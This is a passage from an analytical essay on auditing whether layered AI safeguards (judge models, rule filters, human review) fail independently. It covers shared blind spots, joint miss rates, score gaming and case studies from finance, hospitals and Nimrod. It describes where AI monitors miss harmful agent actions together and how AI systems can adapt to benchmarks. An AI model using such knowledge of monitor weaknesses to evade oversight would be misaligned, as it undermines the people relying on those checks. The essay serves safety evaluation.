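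Agreement among wrong answers differs from a joint miss rate because it doesn't measure how often both models are wrong. It is also uninformative for safeguards that can only block or allow, since two layers that miss the same harmful case have both allowed it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied something closer to a safeguard. They had nine judge models mark the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the marked model's accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked a smaller Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across 130 models, the study also found that errors become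 more similar as models become more capable. Upgrading both an agent and its judge could therefore make their errors more similar.

Even when changing vendors lowers the correlation between two models, it may barely change the share of errors that both miss. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims. It read each model's verdict with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. The average correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was 8.9% for pairs from different families, only slightly below the 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With a second type of probe, that share was slightly higher across families than within them.

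How often two safeguards both miss depends on their individual accuracy as well as their correlation, so a partner's lower accuracy can cancel the benefit of its lower correlation. Joint miss rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, a far larger spread than the difference between families, so an auditor learns much more from testing the actual pair than from knowing who the vendors are.

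Adding more judges does not help much either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judge models carries about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

Together these studies make a good case that using a model from another vendor adds little independence. The evidence that using a different mechanism adds a lot is thinner, because it comes mainly from one rule layer. Yang also tested the layers on 558 risky code snippets that another team had collected, and every layer missed most of them. Pairs that included the rule layer scored 0.43 to 0.49, only about halfway from complete overlap to independence, though pairs of judges scored lower, at 0.11 to 0.19.

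### Repeating the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI

In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write a missile-defence program, then ran every version on a million random inputs. Javier Ron, Benoit Baudry and Martin Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using the original specification. They combined 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 admission tests.

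Of those 48 programs, 27 never failed on the million inputs. The others failed together far more often than expected by chance, mostly because of one geometrical mistake. Each program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. Of 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

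Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote among three. But one program accounted for 10,469 failures, more than half of the total, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. Much of the improvement therefore came from outvoting that program. Voting could not remove the shared mistake when two of the three programs contained it, and the worst combinations still failed 419 times.

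*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) replicates the single-program test more broadly, using 12 models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was 24%.

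Changing the prompting strategy had almost no effect on which tests a program failed. This is some reason to doubt that separate prompt templates would achieve much in the Delegation Risk Framework's code-review example, although writing programs differs from reviewing them.

Nogueira and colleagues also report that failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size. Their measure of overlap was 2.0 standard deviations above chance on ordinary tests and 3.4 on edge cases. But this measure grows with the number of tests, and each problem had about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones, which alone could explain much of the difference.

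### Hard cases or shared blind spots?

Layers can fail together because they share a flaw or because a case is hard for all of them, and these causes need different remedies. Replacing one of two related models can remove a shared flaw, but it helps little with a case that is hard for every available model.

Researchers disagree about how much of the measured overlap comes from question difficulty. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reanalyses a leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used and shows that the excess correlation shrinks once the statistical model accounts for some questions being harder than others. But Goel and colleagues found models only slightly more similar on harder questions and concluded that difficulty is not a significant confounder. The two results are compatible because Goel and colleagues were explaining why errors converge as models improve. Difficulty could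 cause much of the overlap at any given time without causing that trend.

Yang tried to measure directly how much of the judges' excess joint misses could be explained by difficulty, grading each harmful action by how many of the layers outside the pair missed it. The result ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which layers Yang used for grading and how escalations were counted. Yang concludes that the figure cannot be determined from the data.

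Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, built an entanglement index that adjusts for difficulty. To compare two models, they first calculate d, the share of the other models that got a question wrong. From each model's record they then estimate p, its chance of failing a question of that difficulty. The index is the average over all questions of

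(1 − d) × (B − p₁ × p₂)

where B is 1 if both models failed and 0 otherwise. The bracket measures joint failure beyond what difficulty predicts, and the factor in front gives more weight to easy questions. Suppose two models both fail a question that only 10% of the others fail, and each had a 10% chance of failing it. The question contributes 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.89. If all these figures are 90% instead, it contributes 0.1 × 0.19, or about 0.02. A second index measures how often two models choose the same wrong option, after allowing for how tempting each option is.

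Kuai and colleagues estimated both indices for 18 models from six families on 1,000 biology and psychology questions. They then had three of the models act as judges on law and business questions, and measured over-endorsement, which is how much less reliable a judge's approvals were for a given model than for models in general. The two indices had rank correlations with over-endorsement of 0.51 and 0.52 on these questions, and 0.44 and 0.46 on mathematics problems. A plain correlation of the models' errors was almost unrelated to over-endorsement (0.06), so the adjustment for difficulty appears to add useful information.

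These results are encouraging but modest. Three judges and 17 other models give at most 51 pairs, and the pairs are not independent observations because they share models. Kuai and colleagues also tried six weightings of easy questions, and the headline figures use the one that produced the strongest correlations. With no extra weight on easy questions, the first index's correlation was 0.29 on law and business and 0.03 on mathematics. The indices also added little when the three judges voted together. Weighting their votes by accuracy alone gave 88.1% correct verdicts, and taking entanglement into account gave 88.2%.

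The index also cannot detect a blind spot that all 18 models share, which is where an auditor would most want coverage. If every model fails a question, d is 1 and the question contributes nothing, so a shared blind spot looks the same as a hard question. Kuai and colleagues acknowledge other limits: the method compares only two models at a time, does not identify causes, and gives a snapshot of models that vendors keep changing. It also requires questions with known answers, but many cases that safeguards face in use have none.

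### A better layer can leave the system no safer

An auditor who tests each layer alone can misjudge how much it adds to the other layers. If escalations count as misses, Yang's rule layer missed 13.9% of the harmful actions and the four judges missed 13.3% on average. For each set of three judges, Yang counted the harmful actions that got past all three but were stopped by the fourth judge or by the rule layer. Summed over the four sets, the fourth judge stopped 22 and the rule layer stopped 86.

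Yang then added a pack of rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the number of extra actions the layer stopped stayed at 86. Nearly every harmful action the new rules caught was one that all four judges already caught, and none had got past three of them.

On the cloud-related actions, the pack made the rule layer and the OpenAI judge look less independent, reducing them from 1.96 to 1.71 multiplication-equivalent layers. The same number of actions got past both as before, so the protection from the pair had not changed. An audit based on individual miss rates would still have shown an improvement, while one based on independence would have shown a decline.

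Independence also helps little if the layer rarely catches harmful actions. Those cloud-related actions came from a set that Yang had kept out of the tuning, and the original rules did not target that domain. The rules missed 46 of the set's 87 harmful actions (52.9%), compared with about 6% on each of the other two sets. Even if such a layer fails independently, it lets through about half of the harmful actions that the other layer misses.

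This result led Yang to withdraw a conclusion. Combining the rule layer with a judge beat combining two judges in all 12 comparisons on the largest set of actions, but in only one on the held-out set.

### Counting escalations and recording versions

Yang's layers could also return the verdict "review", which passes the action to a human. The OpenAI judge returned it for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more often than any other layer. If a review counts as a catch, the judge missed 1.4% of harmful actions and was by far the most accurate layer. If a review counts as a miss, it missed 9.8%, close to the next-best judge's rate.

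The same choice affected how much this judge seemed to add to the other three. It appeared to stop 21 actions that they had missed, but it had referred 8 of those to a human instead of stopping them. The apparent benefit of mixing vendors also halved when reviews counted as misses. Yang lists five conclusions that this choice reversed, though in some of them only the size of the effect changed, not its direction.

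The right count depends on the human reviewers, whom the study did not include. If they caught 80% of the actions that the OpenAI judge referred to them, the judge's effective miss rate would be about 3%. If nobody read the referrals and the actions went ahead, it would be 9.8%. Yang recommends reporting both counts.

The model under test can also change during an audit. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one of the judges, but Claude Opus 4.8, an older version, answered in 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of these, the only sign was a log field recording which model had replied. The substitution affected 79% of the harmful actions in the held-out set but only 32% in the tuning set, so comparing the judge's performance on the two sets would partly have meant comparing two models.

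Miss rates can differ greatly between versions of a model. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a run that held the version fixed. Results can also differ under the same version name. Yang had recorded an older set of verdicts, collected under different conditions, as coming from Sonnet 4.6. That set contained 38 misses and 6 false alarms, compared with 21 misses and 76 false alarms in the later run.

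The pattern of overlap was much more stable than these rates. In the run with fixed versions, pairs of judges were equivalent to 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and pairs that included the rule layer to 1.88 to 2.18, almost the same as before. Yang's finding about mechanisms therefore holds up better than any single miss rate when model versions change.

### Finding no correlation does not establish independence

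The rule layer showed no significant correlation with any of the four judges it was paired with. The layers could fail independently, or 560 harmful actions could be too few to detect a dependence. The 7 joint misses in the opening example are compatible with a true joint miss rate of about 0.5% to 2.6%, which corresponds to a tax of 0.4 to 1.8.

Yang wrote down in advance what would count as evidence of independence, although some results for the same layers were already known. The main test used the odds ratio, which is the odds that the rule layer misses an action when the judge has missed it, divided by the odds when the judge has caught it. A ratio of 1 means no association. A pair of layers passed if the 90% confidence interval for its ratio lay between 0.5 and 2.

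No pair passed the stricter test. For three of them, the interval would have been too wide to pass even if the measured ratio had been exactly 1, and one interval ran from 0.31 to 10. All four pairs passed a looser test, which required a correlation below 0.30. But two judges with an odds ratio of 8.5 also passed it, so the looser test cannot distinguish dependent layers from independent ones. Yang concludes that the study detected no coupling but did not establish independence.

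Larger samples would help, but the required size grows quickly as the acceptable miss rate falls. Suppose an auditor wants 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of harmful cases get past every layer (joint misses). If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no joint misses in n cases would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% at n = 2,995, so the auditor needs about 3,000 harmful cases with no joint misses. If one case gets through, the requirement rises to about 4,700. A limit of 0.01% would require about 30,000 cases with no joint misses.

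A perfect result on a small sample supports a much weaker claim than a failure rate of zero. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports a comparison of 52 models in which at least one model correctly answered each of 130 difficult science questions. The true rate of questions that all the models fail could still be as high as about 3%. Estimating that rate from pairs of models is no substitute for testing more cases. On a set of mathematics problems, all the models failed on the same 5.2%, about 2.5 times the rate predicted by a statistical model based on pairwise correlations.

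Measuring the tax itself takes even more data. An auditor needs roughly 100 joint misses to estimate it to within about 20%. Two independent layers that each miss 10% of harmful cases produce 10 joint misses per thousand, so the test needs about 10,000 harmful cases. With three such layers, it needs about 100,000.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent samples of the requests the system will receive in use. Three thousand rewordings of a hundred requests contain far less information than three thousand different requests. Collecting cases from live traffic avoids that problem but is slow. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, finding 3,000 harmful ones means searching through about 30 million.

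Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid the need for labels by giving two judges both a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Even if we don't know which claim is true, a judge that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if both judges accept both claims, they share an error.

Across four sets of claims, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both judges accepted in their text answers, after a correction for their tendency to say yes. The remaining shared errors produce no contradiction. In some of them, both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, and without labels those verdicts look the same as two correct ones. An auditor can use the check to prove that two judges share errors, but a clean result does not show that they share none.

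## How scoring can displace expert judgment

Testing leaves an auditor with choices that no test can settle, such as which layers to run together, which cases to use, and when a clean result looks too good to be true. People who have worked with a system for years often make such choices by tacit judgment, and a score can push that judgment aside in four ways:

- People work to raise the score instead of the protection it stands for.
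- They stop collecting information that the score doesn't use.
- They keep the records in order and neglect the work that the records describe.
- Readers treat a finished audit as reassurance in itself.

Most of the evidence comes from finance, medicine and industrial safety. No organisation is known to have used the Delegation Risk Framework's audit, so its effect on AI developers' judgment has to be inferred from those fields.

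### Knowledge that experts cannot write down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term "tacit knowledge". He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that we can pick out a familiar face from a huge crowd but usually cannot explain how we recognise it.

The political scientist James C. Scott used the Greek word *métis* for practical knowledge gained from local experience. His *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how governments standardised surnames, measures and records so that officials could count and tax people, and what such simplification can destroy. In Prussia, for example, scientific foresters planted a single species of tree. The plantations did well at first, but many of the trees later died because the forest had lost the variety that kept it healthy.

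The Delegation Risk Framework applies Scott's warning to its own method. Its page *Legibility and Control* cautions that making relationships explicit "can destroy the informal, adaptive systems that actually work". The page's examples of métis include a nurse who senses that something is wrong before any test confirms it, and an AI operator who knows that one prompt works better than another but can't say why. Another is knowing how a system's components actually interact, rather than how their designers meant them to, which is the knowledge an independence audit needs.

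The page recommends understanding why a system works before standardising it, formalising gradually, and leaving room for informal adjustment. The advice is sensible, but the support for it is historical. The page gives no actual case for its claims about software, such as the claim that strict interfaces between programs make systems brittle.

Some expert knowledge, like the nurse's unease, is hard to write down. Other knowledge would fit in one sentence, such as an engineer's observation that human reviewers approve nearly everything in the last hour of a shift. An extra field on the worksheet would capture the engineer's observation, but to use the nurse's unease, an organisation has to give the nurse a say in the decision. This leaves open how often such unease is right.

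### When the score becomes the target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once the authorities relied on them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

The Delegation Risk Framework's ten-point diversity score is open to this problem. Suppose a developer uses three language-model judges from three vendors. One checks an agent's action beforehand, one during the action and one afterwards, and the judges' training data overlap. The table compares this system with the code-review example from earlier, in which two models and a static analyser all run at the same stage:

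| Dimension | Three language-model judges | Two models and a static analyser |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | 2 | 2 |
| Architecture | 0 | 1 |
| Training data | 1 | 1 |
| Methodology | 0 | 1 |
| Timing | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 5 |

Both systems just reach the site's mark for "healthy", although one has three judges that are all the same kind of mechanism and the other includes the analyser. The Delegation Risk Framework's vendor concentration index would flag both, as it does any system with three equal vendors, so neither measure distinguishes the two designs. Yang's measurements suggest that the difference matters, because judges shared far more misses with one another than with a list of fixed rules.

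The three judges together earn five points, four of which come from the choice of vendors and the schedule. The points for timing have some basis, since a check after the action can use evidence of what happened. But that check comes too late to stop an irreversible action, and a judge that misses a disguised command beforehand may also miss it afterwards. A manager who has to reach a score of 5 could choose this design in good faith, because signing a contract with another vendor is often easier than building and maintaining a different kind of check.

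This example is hypothetical, but people have adapted to tests in other industries. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised when a car was undergoing an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) uses this case to argue that AI makes the problem worse. Volkswagen needed people to study the test and design a way around it, whereas an AI model can adapt to a test without anyone planning it if developers feed benchmark results into training.

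A test can also lose its value without anyone gaming it deliberately. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that material from several standard benchmarks had accidentally got into the training data. A high score on such a benchmark may partly reflect familiarity with the questions.

Gasser and colleagues conclude that every metric decays under enough pressure to optimise it. Their essay argues from examples, which support the weaker claim that metrics decay often enough for auditors to plan for it. The automatic route also applies to only part of an independence audit, since training a model cannot change how many vendors a company uses. But a developer could tune a verifier on the framing test's 20 cases, which would improve its result on those cases and might leave it just as easy to sway on others. Yang's rule layer did far worse on the held-out cloud-related actions than on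 familiar ones, although nobody was gaming that test.

Audit scores also cause trouble when people's rewards depend on them. Allford writes in *The process safety audit* that scoring in the chemical and oil industries "often attracts more heat than light" because individual and site bonuses reflect the result. Allford also mentions a published guide by A. S. Bunker on how to take control of an audit away from the auditors.

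### Information that nobody reports

Mortgage lending provides the best evidence that people neglect information that a score's readers never see. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) examines subprime mortgages that US lenders issued and sold to investors between 1997 and 2006. The investors saw a few reported facts about each loan, such as the borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the home's value. They did not see what a loan officer might learn in conversation, for example that the borrower was about to lose their job.

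A lender that ignores such a warning can lose money if it keeps the loan, but usually doesn't if it sells the loan at a price based on the reported facts. As lenders sold more of their loans, they came to set interest rates by the reported facts alone. Among borrowers with the same reported facts, those who received loans became riskier in ways those facts didn't show.

Rajan, Seru and Vig then took a statistical model fitted to loans from the period when lenders sold fewer of them and applied it to later loans. It predicted too few defaults, and its errors were systematic for borrowers whose unreported circumstances mattered most. The model had been accurate earlier partly because lenders also used judgment outside it. Once they stopped, a given credit score no longer indicated the same risk as before.

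An independence score could fail in the same way. Suppose an auditor finds a modest correlation between two judges from different vendors at companies whose engineers also routinely compare prompts, permissions and summaries. If other companies adopt the score and their engineers stop making those comparisons, the correlation may no longer hold. This is an inference, and it is stronger for developers that use their scores to satisfy customers, insurers or regulators. Their incentive is similar to that of lenders, who profited from selling loans that looked good on paper. A team that audits its own system for its own use may have no such incentive.

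In Dutch hospitals, by contrast, auditors gathered informal knowledge but found it hard to pass on. Van Gelderen and colleagues (2017) surveyed all 89 hospitals in the Netherlands, of which 76% responded, and interviewed 43 people in six of them. The hospitals' internal audit teams read documents, visited departments and talked to staff. Board members said the visits and conversations revealed "soft signals", such as poor communication or departments that did not cooperate. They considered these signals especially informative about the safety of care, but the signals were hard to turn into reportable facts and were missing from the audit reports.

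One interviewee thought an audit should begin by asking people why they liked working there, and added that nobody could fit the answer into three sentences of a report. In three of the six hospitals, the board received only a summary of the headlines from several audits. In another, it received a letter with recommendations and had to ask the department for the full report.

The hospital auditors left some of what they knew out of their reports, whereas the lenders had stopped using information available to them. The first problem could lead to the second, since an auditor whose notes on teamwork never reach the board has less reason to take them next time. Van Gelderen and colleagues did not observe this, and the boards they interviewed still valued the soft signals.

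An AI audit could lose information in much the same way. Suppose an engineer tells the auditor that human reviewers trust one judge's summaries so much that they rarely open the raw log, and that the team worries about this most when an agent has been working for hours. The Delegation Risk Framework's worksheet lets the auditor record this as a "strong" influence between the judge and the reviewers. That rating would show that the problem exists but omit the detail about long sessions, which a tester could use to decide where to look.

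### How checklists change what auditors notice

Accounting researchers have run experiments on how checklists affect judgment. Financial auditors have to assess the risk that managers have committed fraud, and audit firms often give them a list of "red flags", such as a weak board of directors or unusually heavy debt. The list is meant to keep auditors from overlooking warning signs.

In 1989 Karen Pincus compared auditors who used a red-flag questionnaire with auditors who did not. Wood summarises the result in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*. The questionnaire made no significant difference on a case without fraud, but on a case with fraud, auditors who used it rated the risk lower than those who did not. The questionnaire therefore seems to have made the two cases harder to tell apart.

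Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a case based on a fraud that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had prosecuted. Auditors with a standard risk checklist again rated the risk lower than auditors without one. The experiment also tested a standard audit programme, a ready-made list of procedures. Auditors given the programme designed less effective plans for investigating fraud, judged against a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated, and were no more willing to consult a fraud specialist than auditors without it.

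Every auditor in that experiment saw a fraud case, so a checklist that made people rate all companies as less risky would have produced the same lower ratings. Pincus's no-fraud case is some evidence against that explanation.

Pincus suggested two reasons why a list of warning signs could make a fraud look less likely. Auditors with the questionnaire might have considered fewer relevant facts, or they might have balanced good signs against bad ones while the others concentrated on the bad. Wood tested another explanation, called dilution, in which irrelevant information weakens the effect of relevant information. A list of red flags gives the auditor a picture of a typical fraudulent company, and the auditor treats any mismatch between the client and that picture as reassuring, even if it has no bearing on fraud. For example, the number of paid holidays doesn't match any red flag, so it makes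 the company look a little more honest.

Wood asked 140 auditors from four large firms to assess an imaginary publisher of college textbooks. Some received only relevant facts, and others received irrelevant ones as well. The irrelevant facts lowered the risk ratings more among auditors who had a red-flag list, even when the case contained strong signs of fraud. Wood split the auditors into eight groups of only about 17 or 18 people each.

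An auditor using a list of warning signs for entanglement can make the same mistake. In the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment, the programs that coding agents wrote often shared failures across programming languages. An auditor might still be reassured that two safeguards use different languages, because the pair no longer looks like a typical shared failure.

These experiments used short written cases, and Wood's participants had about three years' experience on average. Earlier research that Wood cites found no dilution among partners and experienced managers, so checklists may do the most harm to the less experienced people they are meant to help. Technology for structured brainstorming can also reduce auditors' performance, according to the American Accounting Association's *Recent Research on the Identification, Assessment, and Response to Fraud Risks*, which summarises a review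 of studies from 2017 to 2023. The summary links better work to the audit partner's leadership, a sceptical disposition and how the team collaborates.

The participants in these studies were not assessing AI safeguards. A list of possible dependencies also differs from a list of fraud signs because many of its items, such as a shared database, are facts that an auditor can look up. So the fraud experiments are most relevant to the parts of an independence audit where the auditor has to combine many signs into one judgment, such as the overall risk grade.

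### When paperwork replaces the work

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, described auditing as a ritual in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors can rarely inspect all the work they are supposed to vouch for, so they inspect the organisation's own system of controls instead. This requires the organisation to produce records that an outsider can check. The audit makes the organisation look accountable whether or not it improves the work.

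Power saw two ways this can go wrong. An organisation may keep its audits apart from its daily business, so they have little effect on it, or the demands of auditing may spread into the business until people arrange their work around whatever leaves a record. He was interpreting how auditing spread, mainly in Britain, and didn't measure how often either outcome occurs.

Allford reports that investigators of the 2005 disasters at the Texas City refinery and the Buncefield fuel depot criticised earlier audits for checking that safety systems existed but not that they worked. Allford also cites *Weighing the Pig Never Made It Heavier*, a 2011 Australian paper by Verna Blewett and Valerie O'Keeffe. Its criticisms of workplace safety audits include paperwork for its own sake, the difficulty of scoring, and auditors who lack independence or competence.

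Safety researchers use the word "auditism" for workplaces where the idea of an audit shapes how people do their work and talk about it. Crews on Norwegian ships and workers on fish farms have described it in interviews. Shipping companies often buy a ready-made safety management system that is sure to satisfy an auditor but contains procedures that don't fit the vessel. One chief officer said such a system made it easy to pass an audit without a single fault but did nothing to help the crew. The captain of a bulk carrier complained that signing forms and writing reports took time away from being a good sailor. A manager at a fish farm said every task needed a procedure, because somebody would take the blame if anything went wrong without one.

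The interviewees have seen both the paperwork and the work it covers, so their accounts are worth taking seriously. But the interviews can't show how many accidents the paperwork caused or prevented, and safety management systems have benefits that these complaints leave out.

For AI safeguards, the clearest parallel is a human review step that appears in the architecture diagram but isn't carried out in practice. An auditor who sees a review procedure, trained staff and a log of referrals might count every referral to a human as a catch. Counting referrals this way made one of Yang's judges look far more accurate. The count is correct only if the reviewers read the cases and stop the harmful ones, and the auditor would have to test this by sending known harmful cases through the queue.

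### The comfort of a completed audit

Even an honest audit can reassure its readers too much. Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae argue in *Audit masquerade* (2024) that safety audits provide comfort instead of treating serious problems. According to Peter Bateman's summary in the New Zealand workplace-safety magazine *Safeguard*, Hutchinson found that audits were not effective at detecting the weak signals that warn of disaster, so they served more as comfort than as a way to find serious problems.

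Safety practitioners who replied to Bateman interpreted this differently. One said that it matched experience, including a case in which someone had died, and suggested comparing the causes of disasters with the audits that came before them. Another said that audits were never meant to detect weak signals, and that this was better left to the people who know the work best. A third blamed poor auditors and said that a competent one asks to see the work as well as the paperwork.

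If an audit can't detect early warnings, a board that takes a clean report to mean there are none has false assurance, however well the auditor did the job. It may be fair to auditors to reply that audits have a different purpose, but that doesn't protect the people who rely on their reports.

Confidence in audits can survive an accident. Risktec's *Internal auditing of process safety* describes a survey that asked respondents to imagine a major accident following an audit. Only about 30% agreed that the audit had failed. It can be reasonable not to blame the audit, because an audit examines only a sample and an accident can start elsewhere. But an organisation that never counts an accident against its audits will struggle to find out if they give poor warning.

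The audits also reassured the Dutch hospital boards. Board members said that discussing the results regularly made them feel in control, though one added that serious incidents could still happen. One interviewee said that having an audit system helped the supervisory board trust the directors. Yet two-thirds of the hospitals carried out these audits only once every four years. Van Gelderen and colleagues asked how useful people found the audits but did not measure whether patients became safer, so their study doesn't show whether the boards' confidence was justified.

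For AI, Gasser and colleagues worry most about single scores. A model can become safer in one respect and worse in another, and a combined score hides the change and encourages overconfidence. An independence score seems likely to have this problem too, since the same tax can come from 10,000 test cases or from a look-up table. Researchers could test this at low cost by giving two groups of managers the same audit findings, adding a risk grade to one group's report, and asking everyone to estimate the joint miss rate and say how sure they are. The grade creates false assurance if it makes managers more certain but no more accurate.

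### What standard questions protect

Experts who work without a fixed structure have their own blind spots. According to Allford, safety auditors may concentrate on problems they have met at other sites, and they may notice whatever is loud, recent or easy to see while overlooking something more informative. Auditors from inside the company know where trouble tends to occur, but they can identify too closely with the site they are examining.

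A standard list of questions is a partial remedy. With a list, an auditor is less likely to forget to ask about a shared database when everyone is talking about jailbreaks. Favouritism is also harder, because the auditor has to ask friendly and unfriendly teams the same awkward questions, and a colleague can later see which ones went unanswered. The studies above did not test these benefits, but they are plausible. The Delegation Risk Framework's code-review example depends on the first, since its worksheets revealed a shared prompt template that nobody had thought to mention.

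Scoring can also support judgment rather than displace it, because a formal record can help people speak up and act on what they know informally. *Understanding how and why audits work* (Hut-Mossel, Ahaus and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 85 papers on hospital audits to find out what makes them succeed. In several studies, staff used audit data to convince managers that something had to change. Audits also made it easier to correct a senior colleague. One staff member said they would never have told a doctor to wash their hands without a hand-hygiene audit.

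This happened only where staff felt safe. In hospitals where careers depended on pleasing superiors, junior doctors saw audits as a threat and did not engage with them. Audits that staff started were more likely to bring lasting change than audits that outsiders imposed. Improvement after external audits tended to level off within a few years, and preparing for them sometimes took time away from patients or delayed more useful projects.

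The review's evidence is limited. Of the 85 papers, 66 were case studies and only one was a randomised trial, and Hut-Mossel and colleagues rated 30 as low in quality. The review is therefore more useful for understanding how audits can work than for estimating how often they do.

HSSIB's *culture follows structure* makes a broader case for formality. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, credits aviation, nuclear power and rail with very large reductions in harm after they made safety management a formal, legally required part of how organisations operate. Technology and training in those industries also changed during those decades, so the formal systems may explain only part of the reduction. HSSIB adds that assurance should honestly check whether controls work rather than exist to provide comfort.

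The favourable and unfavourable findings can be reconciled by looking at how the results were used. Audits helped hospital staff when the results led to a conversation with someone who could act on them. In the fraud experiments, checklists replaced part of the auditors' own thinking and did harm. Similarly, Asare and Wright found that auditors who rated the risk of fraud higher did not design better plans but were keener to consult a specialist. A high entanglement tax might likewise be most useful as a reason to bring in a red team. The danger is that a low tax could lead a developer to conclude that it doesn't need one.

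### Checking whether the score still works

Gasser and colleagues propose that organisations use several measures, each covering one aspect of a system, instead of a combined score. The diversity score passes the three-judge system and the concentration index flags it, so a manager who sees both has a reason to ask questions. But both measures depend on counting vendors, so neither distinguishes three judges from two models and an analyser. A count of the harmful cases that get past every layer could distinguish them, because it measures failures directly.

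Another proposal is to give every major evaluation framework an expiry date and regularly check whether its metrics still track the risks they are meant to measure. Warning signs include a sudden jump to top scores, shrinking differences between the best systems, and test improvements that don't carry over to real use.

For the diversity score, such a check would be simple but expensive. Auditors would take systems with different scores, run every layer of each system on the same new set of harmful cases, and see whether higher scores go with a lower entanglement tax. They would repeat the test after developers had known the scoring rules for a year or two. If many developers had by then reached a score of 5 by spreading similar judges across vendors and stages, the link between the score and the tax should have weakened, and the auditors would have reason to change or retire the score.

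## Accidents and near misses that tested formal assurance

Aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight have relied on formal assurance for decades, and official inquiries have documented some of its failures in detail. An inquiry can compare what an organisation certified or calculated with what people close to the system knew at the time, and trace how managers chose between the two. In three of the cases below, managers relied on formal assurance that did not justify their decision to go ahead. In the fourth, a formal study drew attention to a danger that regulators were neglecting.

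### Nimrod: an adviser approves an unfinished analysis

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. BAE Systems drew up the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, with a project team from the UK Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, a separate company, was the independent adviser. In 2004 BAE presented its work as complete, and QinetiQ signed it off.

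Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the findings of Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry. BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One hazard with both labels was a catastrophic fire around one of the aircraft's ducts. BAE had assigned these labels itself, so it had every reason to know how much work remained. Yet at the handover meetings it gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that they could sign off the work.

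On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, fuel had met a very hot ignition source in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no fire protection.

Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that the Nimrod crash was avoidable. Extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* call the safety case "riddled with errors" and assign BAE substantial responsibility for its failure and QinetiQ a share. BAE replied that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Even if BAE was right, that would not excuse an analysis that left so many hazards open. The government accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84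 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009).

QinetiQ was organisationally independent, but BAE's account of the work influenced what QinetiQ believed about it. QinetiQ could have relied less on that account by checking the status of each hazard in BAE's records.

### Davis-Besse: a risk estimate above the limit

In 2001 a nuclear plant in South Carolina found cracks in its nozzles, the tubes that pass through the steel lid of a reactor vessel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the operators of similar reactors either to shut down and inspect their nozzles by 31 December or to justify waiting. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March 2002.

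NRC staff estimated how much a cracked nozzle would add to the risk of damage to the reactor core. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit office, reconstructs the calculation. The staff multiplied the yearly chance that a nozzle would break and release coolant by the chance that such a leak would damage the core:

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 per year, or about 1 in 18,500

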